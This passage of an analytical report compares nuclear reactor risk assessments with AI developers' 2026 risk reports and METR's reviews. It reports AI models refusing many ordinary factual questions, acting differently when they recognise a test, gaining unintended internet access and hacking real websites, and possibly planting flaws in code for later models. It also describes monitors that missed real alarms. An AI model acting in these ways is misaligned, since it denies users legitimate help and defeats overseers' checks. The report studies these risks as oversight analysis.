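Gordon Thompson, who had argued for a filtered vent at the hearing in 1983, wrote the critique for the environmental group Riverkeeper. It concerned accidents in which the steam generators run dry while the reactor stays at high pressure. Hot gas could then burst the thin tubes inside the generators, and radioactive material could escape through safety valves outside the containment. Thompson estimated that such accidents made up half of all core damage at each unit, and assumed that every one of them would cause a large early release.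 Entergy had put the chance of such a release at 3.6 percent of core damage accidents at unit 2, so the corrected chance was

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.518, or about 52 percent.

The difference affected whether it was worth strengthening the steam system so that burst tubes would not open the valves, which would cost $13 million. Entergy valued the expected cost of accidents over the 20 extra years at $10.7 million for each unit, so even eliminating every accident would not justify the work. Thompson estimated that preventing this kind of release was worth $47.3 million at unit 2 and $23.4 million at unit 3, more than enough to justify it.

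Thompson's figure is closer to a worst case than a best estimate. Its main support was a computer simulation for the NRC in which the hottest tube failed 155 seconds before a large pipe in the reactor's cooling system, nearly four hours into the accident. If the pipe fails first, the pressure drops and the tubes may survive. The tubes will not fail first every time, because the margin is so small. Entergy's much lower figure also needed justification, but the public could not examine it properly because the company had based it on updated risk studies that the NRC did not treat as part of the application and did not publish.

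Lochbaum had made the same complaint about the whole industry in 2000. The examinations of the 1990s were public but out of date, and few owners had sent the NRC their newer studies. Opponents of Indian Point therefore had less to work with in 2007 than in 1983, when they could question under oath the people who wrote a 12-volume study. This also fell short of what the commissioners had promised in 1995 about supporting data.

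Thompson also criticised the omission of deliberate attacks. The NRC's general position was that sabotage was not reasonably expected and would release no more radioactive material than an ordinary accident. Thompson's assumed rate of one successful attack in 10,000 reactor-years is a guess, but leaving attacks out of the total has the same effect as assuming they never happen.

These arguments were still unsettled when the reactors' closure ended them. In January 2017 Entergy agreed with New York State and Riverkeeper to close the reactors early, citing low electricity prices and rising costs. Unit 2 shut down on 30 April 2020 and unit 3 on 30 April 2021.

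### What the rules require in 2026

For existing reactors, PRA still mainly supplements older safety rules. Since 2007, the rules for new plants have gone further, requiring anyone building under the Part 52 licensing route to complete a level-one and level-two PRA before loading fuel and to upgrade it every four years.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an optional licensing route meant for a wider range of designs. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes remain open. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* describes PRA as central to the new route.

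The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, is more flexible than that suggests. Each plant must have a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination, so a developer might not need a full PRA. Whatever the method, its results must help to determine:

- which accidents the design has to withstand
- which equipment matters most for safety
- whether the plant has enough layers of protection
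- which operating conditions could lead to an uncontrolled release

The licensee must update the PRA at least every five years, and any upgrade must follow methods that the NRC accepts. Applicants must also analyse a set of design-basis accidents in the older way, making cautious assumptions and crediting only safety-related equipment and permitted operator actions. This second analysis gives some protection against an optimistic PRA, although applicants may use the PRA to help choose the accidents.

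Under this part of the rule, the NRC mainly has to judge whether the applicant's analysis is good enough, and is not required to repeat the calculation. The agency was still working out how to make that judgment. Before finishing the rule, the NRC (2026) asked the public how it should review a PRA's acceptability and what PRA information applicants should submit. Its guide to judging PRAs for reactors not cooled by ordinary water completed a two-year trial in May 2024, and the staff then reissued it for further trial on real applications.

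An NRC rule completed in October 2026 lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Hale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. That leaves open how much new analysis an independent evaluation will involve.

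Licensees of some new plants will also use risk results to evaluate changes after the plants open. The usual rule for deciding whether a licensee needs the NRC's permission to change its plant may not fit a plant whose licence depends heavily on a PRA. In June 2026 the NRC issued a guide to a risk-informed alternative, described in PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. At a plant using this alternative, an error in the licensee's PRA could affect whether the NRC reviews a change before the licensee makes it.

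## AI developers' risk reports and the same question of who pays, 2025 and 2026

Developers of advanced AI also write the main assessments of their own products' dangers, but no agency licenses those products as the NRC licenses reactors. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed assessments. It released a pilot report on one kind of risk in October 2025 and full "risk reports" in February and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reviewed all or part of each report.

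In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that might help people misuse its models or that was commercially sensitive, but let METR read it. METR (2025) found the removals justified on balance. METR was more critical of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low and cited a small survey of its own staff. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, which supplied some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that risk reports make a company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

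In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, so neither company chose the tests for its own models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. A rival may want bad results, just as an operator may want good ones, but outsiders could check many of the findings because the models were on sale to the public. The exercise did not cover unreleased models, which were central to the later dispute over Anthropic's August report.

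### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any. They may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

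New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators.

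### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. It includes "Model 2", a system the company used internally and did not plan to release. Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model causes serious harm on purpose, from "very low" to "low".

The argument behind that rating has nearly the form of a PRA. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary that quotes much of the original, explains that the company divided the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part,

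risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

A reactor analyst would put a number in each place, but Anthropic used words. It considered severe, widespread and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and thought that people or safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 percent, and another takes them to mean 1 in 20 and 60 percent. The chance of harm that nobody prevents is then

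0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 for the first reader

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for the second.

The two readers differ by a factor of 100 even before considering how large the harm might be. Mowshowitz thought that "very low", "low" and "medium" had no strict definitions either.

Most of the numbers in the report measure things the company could count. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of a set of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, and the company thought a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. One filter in its system for monitoring internal use cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Staff then read about 50 suspicious records a week.

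Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". It gave no probability and wrote that it had no consensus on one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company sounded less confident in this part of the report than it had in February, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

### The factor of two

Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include a numerical threshold for automated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company regards crossing the threshold as a possible early warning, not as evidence that the danger has already arrived.

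In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures for one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

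The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out that the estimate was close to the threshold and that the company was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Indian Point's owners had also emphasised their favourable figures in public, but they printed the unfavourable upper bounds beside them.

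### METR's assessment of 5 November

Before the autumn, METR had limited access to Anthropic's models and data. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days for an evaluation published in September, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal text. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. In October the company gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

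Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the November assessment for eleven weeks, working with Anthropic's internal data and holding about 15 interviews. That is about six person-months, compared with the 20 that Sandia put into its draft on Indian Point. METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

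Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
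| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95 percent range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out doubts about which models to include and how to treat task difficulty, much as the reactor studies' ranges left out doubts about the analysts' own models.

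METR's ratio also depends on its baseline. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, the ratio overstates the later acceleration. The policy instead compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier pace. If that pace was a third higher than METR's baseline, METR's factor of 2 would be 1.5 by the policy's measure.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that meets the policy's second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly".

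Outsiders could check the conclusion only indirectly. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, asked how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, so the discovery of better methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and Cotra assumed two to three. If discovery depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments,

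rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With computing power unchanged, labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Cotra raised this to about 10 because each discovery makes the next one harder. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said AI made them about 12 times faster at their work.

The agreement is weak evidence because the staff voted with emoji reactions and the square root is an assumption. If labour counted for twice as much as computing power in the formula, a factor of about 3 to 5 would have been enough before Cotra's final adjustment.

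### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence, and they listed the important evidence they could not discuss.

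Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

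The reason has some merit, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it would increase the danger. But secrecy also protects a commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. A government body bound to confidentiality could have checked the evidence without giving it to competitors.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's public assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could accept that it had reached the threshold without conceding that its August estimate was wrong.

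### Comparison with the reactor studies

Some researchers want to analyse the risks of AI the way reactor risks were analysed. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow methods from nuclear power and aerospace to trace how an AI system could cause harm and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that anyone has the past cases or the tested theory to justify a probability of human extinction. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can verify. The comparison with Zion and Indian Point that follows is this report's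 own.

The reactor owners and Anthropic both chose the method for their own studies. The NRC's commissioners wrote the questions that the Indian Point hearing had to answer, but Anthropic wrote the policy, the threshold and the report, and changed the threshold's wording between February and August. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in November, which gave it more freedom than a reviewer who only reads a developer's argument.

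The operators held the data in both cases. METR saw records that no outsider had seen before, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The Indian Point owners filed 12 volumes with the NRC, and their opponents could question the analysts about them, whereas Anthropic's critics have only a redacted report and no witnesses to question.

Outsiders could not rerun every part of either analysis. The contractor kept its program for estimating deaths at Indian Point secret, but NRC staff could run the government's version, and the agency later built its own models of every plant. Outsiders can test the Claude models that are on sale, but not Model 2, and this affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump, but the internal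 models made that argument untenable.

Indian Point's owners had counted a modification in their risk study and then postponed it. Anthropic was more careful about its largest planned safeguards, which include much stronger security and a complete, AI-checked record of its critical development work. It said it planned to finish them by the time its models reached the threshold. In April it had announced only that the security projects were under way. The company came closer to taking credit for a safeguard that does not exist when it addressed the risk that a model might plant flaws in computer code to help later models. Part of its argument was that protection should be possible and that it "would invest the resources necessary if required".

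Anthropic also relied on a safeguard that was not running in some chats. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover chats with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of chats affected. After discovering the gap, the company raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". The mistake resembles the one at Zion, where the analysts had relied on room coolers that nobody was testing.

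The nuclear and AI reviews differed most in the reviewers' power to compel answers. The NRC could have closed the reactors, and its judges heard the owners' experts under oath. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it did not request one in August. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. The European Commission can already demand documents and fine a developer that refuses, but it has no hearing in which opponents could question the analysts.

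The reactor analysts also had a much easier subject. Zion's records covered thousands of demands on its valves, and a valve behaves the same way whether or not the demand is a test. AI developers have some counts of this kind. Anthropic found that models in its tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that real websites were hacked in three incidents, or about one in 47,000. But that rate may not apply to the next model, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. METR has also investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Investigators can learn what went wrong in such incidents, but they cannot establish a failure rate from only a few.

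A reactor's basic design stayed the same for decades, so Sandia could spend months on a study of Indian Point and still be reviewing the operating plant. Anthropic, by contrast, already had newer models by the time METR published its review of the July ones.

Reactor analysts also agreed on which harms to count, chiefly early deaths, injuries and cancers. California's law lists several catastrophic dangers from AI, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. The list does not include very fast AI research, the subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic.

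These differences are good reasons not to publish a figure like Zion's one core melt in 19,000 years, but they do not justify Anthropic's wording its public and private statements differently in August. The company already had an estimate close to two and could have published it along with its doubts about it.
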